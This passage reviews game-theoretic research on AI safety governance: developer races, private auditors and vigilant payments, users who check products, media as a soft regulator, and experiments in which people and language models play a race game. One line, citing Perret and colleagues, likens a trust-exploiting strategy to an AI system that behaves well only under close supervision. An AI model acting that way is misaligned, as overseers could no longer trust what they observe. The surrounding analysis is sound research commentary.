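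Developers would lose much more by complying if they were in a race. In the worked example of a short race, a developer that chose AS over AU gave up about 10 per round against a safe rival and about 30 against a careless one. If those losses replaced c_P in the condition u > c_P, the penalty would have to exceed about 10 to 30 per round, even if every user trusted and every regulator enforced.

### Private regulators in a race

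*Both eyes open*, by Bova, Di Stefano and Han, models the race but not users. It examines regulatory markets, a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield in which governments set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies must hire one of these regulators.

A regulator can be of high or low quality. High quality lowers its payoff by 1 but lets it catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, whereas a low-quality regulator never catches one. The regulator, or the government, then slows the caught company to half the speed of a safe one. A slowed company racing a safe one still has one chance in three of winning.

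The government cannot tell the two kinds of regulator apart in advance, but companies can. A company may play AS, play AU, or be safe only when it sees that its regulator is high-quality.

The next table shows a company's payoff per round in the main example, which has the same speed advantage, risk and prize as the worked example of a short race. Like the paper, the table leaves out market income. It also adds a factor of s that seems to be missing from one entry of the published payoff table.

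| | Low-quality regulator, safe rival | Low-quality regulator, unsafe rival | High-quality regulator, safe rival | High-quality regulator, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe company** | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| **Unsafe company** | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

The race is the same Prisoner's Dilemma as before if the regulator is low-quality, but if the regulator is high-quality, a company does better by being safe whatever its rival does. Whether companies are safe therefore depends on whether regulators find it worthwhile to invest in quality.

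### Why bounties fail and vigilant payments work

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay regulators. A bounty pays g for each unsafe company the regulator catches. A "vigilant" incentive pays g to every regulator, but the government takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe conduct. With g = 1.2, a regulator's payoffs are as follows.

| Companies are | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
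|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under high quality | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, low quality is always better for regulators. A larger bounty of 2 would make high quality profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but those companies would soon become safe when they saw a high-quality regulator, and the bounties would stop. The reward model of Alalawi and colleagues has the same flaw. In the simulations, regulators did not invest in quality and companies behaved as if there were no regulators. Bova and colleagues compare the resulting complacency to that of credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2007–8. They add that private regulators who depend on bounties for income may be tempted to invent or exaggerate offences.

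The vigilant incentive works because of the last row. When companies adjust to the regulator, a high-quality regulator sees only safe conduct and keeps its payment, and a low-quality one sees unsafe conduct, misses it and loses the money. High quality is the better choice when

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²),

where r_l and r_h are the profits of low- and high-quality regulators before the incentive, and p_l is the low-quality detection rate. In the example the right-hand side is 1. If low-quality regulators caught half of all offenders, it would be 1.33. In the simulations, high-quality regulators became common in the dilemma zone and most companies there acted safely.

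Success is incomplete because companies that are always safe remove regulators' reason to invest in quality. A low-quality regulator then earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2 (first row). Companies under good regulators can drift from conditional to unconditional safety, since both strategies produce the same behaviour there. Regulators then let their standards slip, and unsafe conduct returns. Companies' readiness to misbehave is therefore what keeps regulators alert.

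The scheme also relies on the government discovering every offence that a regulator misses. If it discovers only a fraction m, a low-quality regulator facing conditional companies keeps its payment in the other cases, and with p_l = 0 the payment must exceed 1/m. At m = 25%, the threshold rises from 1 to 4. Private regulators could still be useful to a government that can find most missed offences, because it may be much easier to establish what went wrong after an accident than to spot the danger beforehand. Bova and colleagues accept that the scheme needs a government that can monitor AI companies independently.

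### Compared with direct regulation

Bova and colleagues also consider a government agency that inspects companies itself, with the same 60% detection rate. It does better than private regulators in the dilemma zone, where it deters all unsafe conduct, but worse in the innovation zone, where it keeps punishing risk-taking that benefits the developers. Private regulators mostly stop investing in quality in the innovation zone, because they cannot deter companies from taking risks and so lose their payments.

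They see this as a useful safeguard when nobody knows how large the risk is. But regulators withdraw because companies are hard to deter, which is good only if the harm to others is small. Bova and colleagues find that when the harm to outsiders is large, over-regulation is no longer an important concern, and higher payments and detection rates are justified.

The case for private regulators also depends on which risks are likely. To find the best payment and detection rate, Bova and colleagues average welfare over speed advantages from 1 to 5 and risks from 0 to 100%, treating all values as equally likely. About 60% of that range lies in the innovation zone and 27% in the dilemma zone. They illustrate large language models with a risk of around 50% and a speed advantage of around 4. At that speed, developers are better off being careless up to a risk of 75%, so regulation would mostly hinder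 them. A reader who expects a smaller speed advantage would draw the opposite conclusion from the same model.

The journal version of *Both eyes open*, which calls the regulators auditors, tests how robust the results are. Reducing the number of auditors from 50 to 10 changed nothing, but reducing the number of AI companies to 10 made the vigilant incentive less effective, because the companies' behaviour became noisier. This is a concern for frontier AI, which has even fewer leading companies.

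Paying 20% of the incentive as a bounty made the scheme collapse, but paying 10% did little damage. The reason may be that a 20% bounty, taken from a total of 1.2, leaves a vigilant payment of 0.96, which is less than the quality cost of 1, while a 10% bounty leaves 1.08. With a larger budget, combining the two payments might do no harm.

Bova and colleagues also tried making auditors partly liable for disasters. A large enough penalty eliminated low-quality auditing except at the lowest risks. They warn, however, that careful auditors might leave the market if they also faced large fines.

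### Who pays the auditor?

Lawmakers have begun to consider similar schemes. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals to license private "independent verification organisations" to certify AI developers. Connecticut passed a law in spring 2026 setting up a pilot with up to five of them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire such organisations to audit how they manage risk. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed.

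Under these proposals, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, which the AI Frontiers essay argues gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The payments in *Both eyes open* come from the government, but Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more to regulators likely to judge them favourably. In their model, this would widen the profit gap between low- and high-quality regulators. If the gap grew from 1 to 2, a vigilant payment of 1.2 would no longer be enough. They argue that a company would find it harder to win over many private auditors than a single agency. However, a company that can choose its auditor needs to win over only one.

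The essay's alternative is to require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer's incentives resemble the vigilant payment more than the bounty, because an insurer collects premiums while nothing goes wrong and loses money when it has overlooked a danger. The government would not need to find missed offences, because claims would reveal them. But an insurer can lose no more than it owns, so this incentive is weakest for disasters too large for any insurer to cover.

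## Users who check and media who report

Auditors and insurers need a government to license them or to require developers to use them. Users can put pressure on a developer without government involvement, by refusing products they believe to be unsafe. In *Trust or Check?*, users inspect developers themselves. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), they can rely on news reports instead.

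### Trust as less checking

In *Trust or Check?*, a user interacts for r rounds with a developer that is either safe or unsafe throughout. In each round, the user decides whether to adopt the product and whether to pay for a check on the developer's conduct. Trust means checking less often, so an observer can measure it separately from adoption. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) applied the same idea to the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

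Users have five strategies.

| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| AllA | Always adopts and never checks |
| AllN | Never adopts and never checks |
| TFT (tit-for-tat) | Adopts in the first round, checks in every round, and adopts again only if the developer was safe in the last one |
| TUA | Starts as TFT. After θ safe rounds in a row, always adopts and checks only with probability p. Returns to TFT if a check finds unsafe conduct |
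| DtG | Starts as TFT. After θ unsafe rounds in a row, stops adopting and checks only with probability p. Returns to TFT if a check finds safe conduct |

In the main example, r is 10, θ is 3 and p is 0.25. A TUA user therefore checks a safe developer 4.75 times on average, while a TFT user checks it 10 times.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, behave somewhat like TUA. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they may have changed how they monitor the agent as well as how much. Users who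 check the agent's work also learn little about whether Anthropic took proper precautions.

### What a check costs and what it prevents

A safe product is worth b_u = 4 per round to its user, and an unsafe one is worth μb_u, a loss of 0.8 when μ = −0.2. A developer earns b_c = 4 from each adoption and pays c = 0.5 per round to be safe. An unsafe developer pays a penalty v whenever a user adopts its product, whether or not that user checks. The model includes some regulation, but the regulator is not a player. Each check costs the user ε, which is unrelated to the ε in the model of regulators.

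The next table gives average payoffs per round when ε = 0.5 and v = 0.1.

| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllA | 4 | −0.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| AllN | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| TFT | 3.5 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| TUA | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| DtG | 3.5 | −0.32 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

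A user who checks buys from an unsafe developer only once in ten rounds. The developer then earns 0.39 per round instead of 3.5, so the loss of sales deters it far more than the penalty does. The paper's payoffs imply that penalties can shrink as relationships get longer, because an unsafe developer still makes only one sale to a checking user, while a safe developer sells in every round. The paper, however, suggests that penalties must grow.

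Checking can also lower a user's overall payoff. A TFT user keeps losing payoff to checks after it has stopped adopting, so when ε exceeds 0.72, it does worse against an unsafe developer than a user who never checks. DtG reduces this loss by checking a distrusted developer less often.

### Which outcomes last

With very large populations, the paper finds three stable outcomes in which all users behave alike and so do all developers.

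| Outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI harms users (μ < 0) |
| Everyone adopts, and developers are unsafe | Unsafe AI is still useful (μ > 0) and v < c |
| Everyone adopts, and developers are safe | v > c |

None of these conditions includes the cost of checking. Once developers are safe, users who never check earn the most, and then only the penalty keeps developers safe. If unsafe AI harms users and v > c, the first and third outcomes are both stable, and the starting point determines which one occurs.

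The cost of checking, ε, matters most when the penalty is too small to ensure safe development by itself. With v = 0.1, the simulations in *Trust or Check?* produced safe development when ε was very low, cycles between safe and unsafe development at ε = 0.5, and unsafe development with no adoption at ε = 1.

The payoffs explain the cycles. If everyone adopts at first, developers do better to be safe as long as more than about 11% of users check. But checking takes effort, and users would rather leave it to others. As developers become safer, users switch to AllA. When too few users still check, unsafe developers spread and checking becomes worthwhile again. The populations cycle around a mixture of AllA users, checking users, and safe and unsafe developers. The paper's formulas allow this mixture at these parameter values, although the paper rules it out.

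| Cost of a check | Users who check, in the mixture | Developers who are safe, in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 49% |
| 1 | 11% | 20% |

Lowering the cost of checking makes more developers safe but doesn't increase the share of users who check, which depends only on what developers gain and lose. When the cost is 1, the share of safe developers in the mixture is close to 17%, the level below which users do better not to adopt at all. A modest downward swing in that share can therefore end adoption, as it did in the simulation.

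In finite populations of 100 users and 100 developers, with β = 0.1, TUA and DtG were common at costs up to about 0.2. Adding them to the other strategies raised adoption at every cost and penalty tested.

The paper also replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which each player estimates each strategy's payoff from its own experience. Players usually chose the strategy with the highest estimate but picked one at random 1% of the time. Many developers were still safe at a checking cost of 1, but none were in the long run at a cost of 2. When players chose at random 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still safe at a cost of 2. Random choices keep some users checking even when another strategy would give them a higher payoff, and this checking benefits everyone else.

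### Developers that exploit trust

*Trust or Check?* leaves out developers that behave well until users trust them and then cut corners. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) include such a strategy in repeated games between two players of the same kind. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well only under close supervision. Trusting cooperators still did well, especially in the Prisoner's Dilemma at intermediate checking costs.

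The same strategy would do badly against TUA users in the example above. A developer that was safe for three rounds and unsafe afterwards would average about 2.4 per round, less than the 3.5 it would earn by staying safe. Betrayal would earn more only if trusting users checked fewer than about 4% of rounds. Occasional checks can therefore be enough to deter betrayal if one bad result ends the relationship.

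Perret and colleagues also found that trust helps when players sometimes make mistakes. Two TFT players can fall into a long series of retaliations after one error, whereas a trusting player overlooks errors in rounds it does not check. But a user who overlooks accidents this way will also miss some deliberate violations.

### Relying on reports

In the media model, a user can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two kinds of outlet. A good outlet investigates developers and is right with probability q, but following it lowers the user's payoff by c_i. Following a bad outlet doesn't lower the payoff, but the outlet is no more accurate than a coin flip. The outlets do not change their behaviour.

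A developer earns b_c when a user adopts its product, and it pays c_c if it makes the product safe. The user gains b_u from a safe product and loses c_u from an unsafe one. The table uses values from one of the paper's simulations: b_u = b_c = 0.4, c_u = 0.8, c_c = 0.2, c_i = 0.05 and q = 0.9.

| User | User's payoff, safe developer | User's payoff, unsafe developer | Safe developer's payoff | Unsafe developer's payoff |
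|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopts | 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Always adopts | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Follows free reports | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Pays for good reports | 0.31 | −0.13 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Free reports recommend safe and unsafe products equally often, so they give developers no reason to make their products safe. They do not help users either, because users would always do at least as well by adopting every product or none.

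Good reports must be accurate enough to influence both sides. Even if every user follows them, a developer gains by being safe only when

c_c < (2q − 1)b_c.

For users, good reports can be the best choice only when

c_i < (2q − 1)b_u c_u/(b_u + c_u).

The paper does not give these two limits, but they follow from its payoffs.

| Accuracy of reports | Highest cost of access | Highest cost of safety |
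|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Cooperation broke down when reports were too inaccurate, when access cost more than about 0.35, or when safety cost more than about 0.25. Higher costs also required more accurate reports. The access limit looks too high, because with the payoffs above even perfect reports would be worth at most 0.27.

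Meeting both conditions does not guarantee safety. In the infinite population, a state where all developers are unsafe and no users adopt is always stable, because users gain nothing by paying for reports when the advice is always not to adopt. In one pair of simulations with equal shares of each user strategy, cooperation survived in cycles when half of developers began safe but collapsed when 45% did. Developers do better by being safe only once 62.5% of users follow good reports, and only a quarter did at the start. Developers therefore became less safe while users were still learning that reports were useful, and in the second case too few safe developers were left for cooperation to survive. Of more than a million starting points, 38.6% led to collapse, so Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider both outcomes relevant.

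Simulated populations of 100 users and 50 developers could escape the bad outcome because players kept experimenting and sometimes copied others who earned less.

### Who pays, and who benefits

In both models, users pay for information and benefit when others pay for it. If most developers are safe, a user who adopts everything avoids the cost of checks or reports. The media model therefore has the same cycle. With the values above, the cycle is centred on a population in which 62.5% of users follow good reports and 88% of developers are safe. Many more users must be informed than in *Trust or Check?*, mainly because safety costs half of a developer's revenue instead of an eighth. If it cost an eighth here too, about 16% would be enough.

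A check always reveals the truth, so a user who checks loses to an unsafe developer only in the first round. Media reports can be wrong, and the model makes them equally likely to misjudge safe and unsafe products. At 90% accuracy, users who follow the reports adopt one in ten unsafe products and reject one in ten safe ones, so safe developers lose sales. An outlet that praised every product would be worse, since its followers would behave exactly like users who always adopt.

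The media model also assumes that only paying users hear the news, but in practice stories spread to people who haven't paid. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues open with a Google search feature that in 2024 suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. A social media post and then news outlets made the story widely known, and Google improved the feature. When news spreads freely, it puts more pressure on a developer, but it also makes it harder for an outlet to charge for the investigation.

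*Media and responsible AI governance* has the outlets pay. They gain reputation b_I for a correct recommendation, lose c_w for a wrong one, and pay c_I to investigate. If an outlet that does not investigate is wrong with probability p_w, and all users follow recommendations, investigating pays when

p_w(b_I + c_w) > c_I.

With p_w = 0.5 and c_w = 1, any positive reputational gain justifies an investigation that costs 0.5, but the gain must exceed 9 to justify one that costs 5. When the rewards were too low, factual reporting collapsed and unsafe development increased.

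Treating p_w as fixed probably overstates how easy it is to sustain good journalism. If 98% of developers are safe, an outlet that calls every product safe is wrong only 2% of the time. It then has little incentive to investigate, for the same reason that users stop checking.

### Seeing what other users do

Making answers easier to check may help less if users imitate each other's carelessness. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 users who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or verify it. Users were more inclined to accept answers unchecked when they saw others do so. As this influence grew from zero to its highest value, the share of verified answers fell from 29% to 0.2%.

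When the influence was moderate and the AI did poorly on hard tasks, users verified 4% of answers. Reducing the burden of verification by three quarters raised this only to 12%, while making verification visible to others raised it to 100%. However, the effect of visibility was set to be more than three times as strong as the influence it had to overcome, and weaker versions worked only partially.

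AI quality is also fixed in Biswas's model. In *Trust or Check?*, where developers respond to their users, a rise in checking from 4% to 12% could matter a great deal, because safety becomes worthwhile for developers when about 11% of users check. The two models measure checking differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

### Harms that users cannot see

In both main models, unsafe products harm the people who use them. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues give the examples of bad medical advice and leaked conversations. They acknowledge that their model leaves out wider harms, such as copyright violations, biased decisions against minorities and political polarisation.

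Self-interested users have no reason to avoid an unsafe product when the harm falls on others. Suppose an unsafe product is as useful to its user as a safe one (μ = 1). A user who checked it and then rejected it would pay for the checks and lose the product's benefit. Everyone therefore adopts, and developers act safely only if the penalty exceeds the cost of safety. Accurate media reports help only if readers care about the victims.

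Journalism can still put pressure on AI companies through people other than users. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention a Vox investigation of contracts that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the coverage, although the clauses did not directly harm ChatGPT's users. A few successful cases do not show how often such pressure works, but the model cannot represent it.

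Users may also fail to deter unsafe developers when disasters are rare. A check in *Trust or Check?* reveals the developer's conduct, but most real users see only results. Suppose users stop adopting for good once they see harm, but an unsafe product causes visible harm in only a fraction of uses. With ten rounds and v = 0.1, an unsafe developer earns more than a safe one if that fraction is below about 2.4%, even if every user is watching. With 1,000 rounds, the limit is about one use in 4,500. If a product caused one disaster in a million uses, almost every user would think it was safe until the disaster happened.

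Neither model includes a race. In a short race, even users who noticed the danger would have little influence, because developers would care much less about lost sales than about the prize. The exception would be a developer that needed users in order to win.

Word of mouth might reveal harms that no single user would notice. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community choosing between an AI agent that seeks approval and one that tries to minimise harm. In the model, users care somewhat about harm to others, share their experiences, and never forget past harm. Under some conditions, the whole community adopts the harm-minimising agent but cannot then leave it. If the agent misjudges what the community values, or if some of its harm appears only after everyone has adopted it, the community is stuck with that harm.

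## Experiments with people and language models

The results described above all come from imaginary developers that follow fixed strategies. In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behaved when they played a small version of Han and colleagues' race game for money. A month later, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game.

### A race between two people

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited participants online and paired them at random, and each player represented a company. The experiment used the same speeds (1 and 1.5 steps) and per-round payoffs as the worked example, so choosing UNSAFE always earned 1.4 units more per round than choosing SAFE. From the fifth round on, the race had a 0.2 chance of ending after each round.

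The prize was 100 units. As in the original game, the risk of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which a player had chosen UNSAFE, but only winners and tied players faced it. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At 90%, two players who always chose UNSAFE would earn an average of 6.8 units each, compared with 59 for two who always chose SAFE.

### The level of risk made little difference

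Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the data supported neither. They predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's choices in the race would be related to their choices in a separate gambling task that measured their appetite for risk.

From the second round on, participants chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. The figures imply that the difference has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points, so a small effect is possible, but not the switch from careless to careful development that the evolutionary models predict between these two levels.

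The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that many people opened with UNSAFE and then reacted to their rival. This group chose UNSAFE 64.0% of the time, which differed significantly from each of the other two groups in simple tests (p = 0.027 and p = 0.016). But those tests treated the two players in a pair as independent, when in fact each influenced the other. The differences were no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for this and for participants' age, sex, nationality and appetite for risk. The groups also took part in different months, and the share of South Africans ranged from 23% in the 60% group to 69% in the 10% group. The evidence that people respond to the level of risk at all is therefore weak.

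### Following the rival

The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analyses, which the team devised after the registered predictions failed. These analyses cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants in 172 pairs. The next table shows the main coefficients from two statistical models. A positive coefficient means UNSAFE was more likely.

| | Main analysis | Model that lets pairs differ in overall carelessness |
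|---|---|---|
| Rival was UNSAFE in the last round | 0.61 (p = 0.002) | 0.28 (p = 0.057) |
| Player was UNSAFE in the last round | −0.19 (not significant) | −0.62 (p < 0.001) |
| Player is one step further ahead | −0.30 (p = 0.048) | −0.29 (p = 0.064) |
| Player was UNSAFE in the first round | 0.22 (p < 0.1) | not included |

The coefficients are changes in log odds. If a player had a 50% chance of choosing UNSAFE after the rival plays SAFE, a coefficient of 0.61 would raise that chance to 65% after the rival plays UNSAFE, and a coefficient of 0.28 would raise it to 57%.

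People probably respond to their rivals, although the size of the effect is uncertain. The software matched strangers at random, so partners had no reason to resemble each other except through what happened in the race. The second model may understate the response because it attributes some of that resemblance to the pair. But in that model, players also tended to switch away from UNSAFE after choosing it, a pattern that is not clear in the main analysis. Neither model can show how one round's action affects the next, because both players' choices depend on everything that has happened before.

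All this explains only a small part of what people did. The main analysis had a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0 means the model predicts no better than one without explanatory factors. Individual choices are always noisy, but other factors could still explain much of the variation.

### Does falling behind make people careless?

The title finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is one of the paper's more fragile findings. Its coefficient of −0.30 is just statistically significant at the usual threshold, and is no longer significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move.

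It also covers only rounds that follow one in which both players chose SAFE. The estimate for each of the other cases is a sum of coefficients from the main analysis.

| What happened in the last round | Odds of UNSAFE when one step ahead, compared with level |
|---|---|
| Both players were SAFE | 0.74 times |
| Only the rival was UNSAFE | 0.92 times |
| Only the player was UNSAFE | 1.19 times |
| Both players were UNSAFE | 1.23 times |

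After choosing UNSAFE, a player was somewhat more likely to choose it again when ahead than when behind. When Fernández Domingos and Han estimated a single effect of position for all rounds, it was slightly positive and not significant. These results might hide a real fear of falling behind, because players get ahead by choosing UNSAFE, so habitual risk-takers are more common among the leaders. An experiment could separate the effect of position from that of habit by randomly starting some players ahead or behind.

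Even a clear effect need not come from fear. A player who is certain to lose faces no setback, so it earns 1.4 units from each UNSAFE round at no risk. For a player who is otherwise certain to win about 110 units, at a maximum risk of 60%, one extra UNSAFE round in a race of ten raises the chance of a setback by six percentage points. That added risk lowers its expected winnings by about 6.6 units. The rules therefore reward a player who is far behind for choosing UNSAFE. A laboratory that is behind in a real race has no such protection if its own products can cause an accident.

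Studies of professional sport offer some independent evidence. Weightlifters have to announce in advance the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure the risk they choose separately from their performance. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero found that competitors just behind the leaders took the greatest risks. In an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking rose from first place to sixth, then fell among lower-ranked athletes.

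If AI developers behaved similarly, one in close second place might be the most dangerous, while one far behind might be relatively careful. Fernández Domingos and Han could easily have missed such a pattern because they assumed that each additional step behind has the same effect.

### A model with four strategies

To explain their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the experiment. Besides AS, AU and CS, it includes the reciprocator that plays UNSAFE first, which they call Conditionally Antisocial Safe (CAS).

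Against AS, CAS plays UNSAFE in the first round, which puts it half a step ahead, then plays SAFE from then on and wins the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90%, this earns it about 97 units, while two AS players facing each other would get 59 each. A population of AS players is therefore never stable in this model.

At a 90% risk, CS does best because it stays half a step behind an AU rival for the whole race and so avoids the setback, from which losers are exempt. Its expected payoff is 16.6 units, compared with 11.8 for the AU player that beats it. If losers faced setbacks too, CS would expect only about 3.3 units in this race, less than the 6.8 an AU player gets against another AU player. Everyone playing AU would then remain an equilibrium even at a 90% risk. The team's prediction that only CS is stable therefore depends on exempting the loser.

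When payoffs strongly affect who copies whom (β = 2) and players rarely switch strategies at random, the model predicts an abrupt change that people did not show. The team considers the best fit to be the predictions with β = 0.01 and a mutation rate of 0.05, meaning that a player who reconsiders its strategy picks another at random 5% of the time.

Pure noise is a useful baseline for this fit. If payoffs had no influence, the model would predict 50% UNSAFE at every level of risk, because its strategies form two mirror-image pairs, AS with AU and CS with CAS. Pham and colleagues report the β = 2 predictions below. The two sets at β = 0.01 are approximate calculations from the model's payoffs for a very large population, and are not from either paper.

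| Maximum risk | People | Pure noise | β = 2 | β = 0.01, total payoffs | β = 0.01, payoffs per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 50% | 99% | 87% | 59% |
| 60% | 56% | 50% | 98% | 64% | 51% |
| 90% | 56% | 50% | 2% | 35% | 47% |

Fernández Domingos and Han write that they use total payoffs. With total payoffs, β = 0.01 is not especially weak selection, because payoffs in this game differ by tens of units. The model predicts the right direction of change but far overestimates its size, and a constant prediction of 50% is closer to what people did in all three groups than the model's predictions. Dividing the payoffs by the average number of rounds makes the fit much better, but largely because the predictions then barely differ from 50%. Both versions predict that carelessness keeps falling between 60% and 90%, which did not happen among people.

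The team claims only that the model reproduces the qualitative pattern. This match is weak evidence for any particular set of strategies, because there are only three group averages and the value of β was chosen to fit them. The model also cannot test the idea that falling behind makes people careless, because none of its four strategies depends on a player's position in the race.

### Language models in the same race

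Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Five were small or fast models from OpenAI and Google, and the other two were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Developers have since released stronger models.

In the first five rounds, people chose UNSAFE 56% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that at 54%. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and GPT-5-nano 17%, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The next table shows how the OpenAI and Google models responded to risk over the whole race, with people's choices from the second round on for comparison.

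| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models played more safely as the risk rose, though the change was much smaller than the evolutionary model predicts under strong selection. Claude Opus 5 responded most strongly to the risk. After the first round, it chose UNSAFE in nearly every decision at low risk and in almost none at high risk. These choices also earn a pair of players the most, since two players who both choose UNSAFE earn slightly more than two who both play safely when the risk is 10%, and far less when it is 90%.

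Models also differed in what their choices depended on. Pham and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict each group's next move from five facts about the race. For people, the rival's last action accounted for 48% of the classifier's reliance on these facts. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose classifier relied most on the gap between the players. These percentages need some caution because the classifiers for people and GPT-5-nano were hardly better than chance at distinguishing SAFE from UNSAFE moves.

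### Are people more diverse?

Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of moves and found 11 common patterns. People showed all 11, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three of them. The researchers conclude that a model can match people's average rate of UNSAFE choices without reproducing the variety in their sequences of moves.

However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. It compares 340 different people with 60 sequences from each model, which are more like one person playing 60 times. People also supplied nearly half of all the sequences, so their habits had more influence on which patterns counted as common. A group of all seven models would look much more diverse than any one of them.

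Instructions can greatly change a model's behaviour. In one set of tests, the prompt gave the company's executive one of six attitudes to risk. Changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of UNSAFE choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the average share stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had chosen beforehand. These measures of risk attitude differ, because the models were told which attitude to adopt, while people's gambles reflected their own preferences. Still, the size of the prompt's effect makes it hard to speak of a model's natural attitude to risk.

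### Races with three to five models

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of GPT-5-nano or GPT-5.4-nano. The share of UNSAFE choices was as follows.

| Players in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| Four | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| Five | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither language model behaved steadily less safely as the number of developers increased, although the evolutionary models predict that safe behavior spreads less easily among more developers. GPT-5.4-nano behaved much less safely in this experiment than in the two-player race, but the payoffs and the prompt had also changed, so the number of rivals may not be the reason.

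GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position in the race, while GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost identically in every position. Without any instruction about risk, GPT-5-nano chose UNSAFE 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% when it was last. With the two most daring attitudes, it chose UNSAFE more often when leading or tied (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably arises because players who choose UNSAFE more often also get ahead more often. The same link between choosing UNSAFE and getting ahead affects the results for people.

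### Did the models understand the game?

A model can give a valid answer without following the race. Pham and colleagues tested this by putting 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model not among the seven. It gave the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it was right about how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and about expected payoffs only 17% of the time.

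Its choices also depended on how the game was presented. In one test, a card that set out the consequences of each action raised its UNSAFE rate from 52% to 61%. In another, which replaced SAFE and UNSAFE with coded letters, the rate varied from 0% to about 33% depending on the story around the game, even though the rules stayed the same.

These failures may be weak evidence about larger models such as Claude Opus 5, which did not take the same test. Without that test, it is unclear whether the larger models are cautious because they calculate payoffs or because they habitually prefer anything labelled "safe".

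### Language models as users, developers and regulators

An older experiment, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (April 2025), used the three-population game of Alalawi and colleagues. In each game, three copies of the same model, either GPT-4o or Mistral Large, played a user, a developer and a regulator. Both models are now badly out of date, so the results are mainly of interest for how much they differed between the two.

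In single-round games, GPT-4o usually refused to adopt the product when it played a user who could not see whether the regulator enforced the rules. When users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o mostly trusted as a user, complied as a developer and enforced the rules as a regulator, as the evolutionary model predicts when the cost of enforcement is low. With Mistral Large, conditional trust instead led users to stay away, developers to break the rules and regulators not to enforce them.

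Over ten rounds, the developers and regulators played by GPT-4o started out cooperative and became less so, while Mistral Large's cooperation dipped and then recovered. When one player at a time was assigned a personality, such as a strict regulator or a risk-taking user, games with either model mostly ended with no trust, compliance or enforcement.

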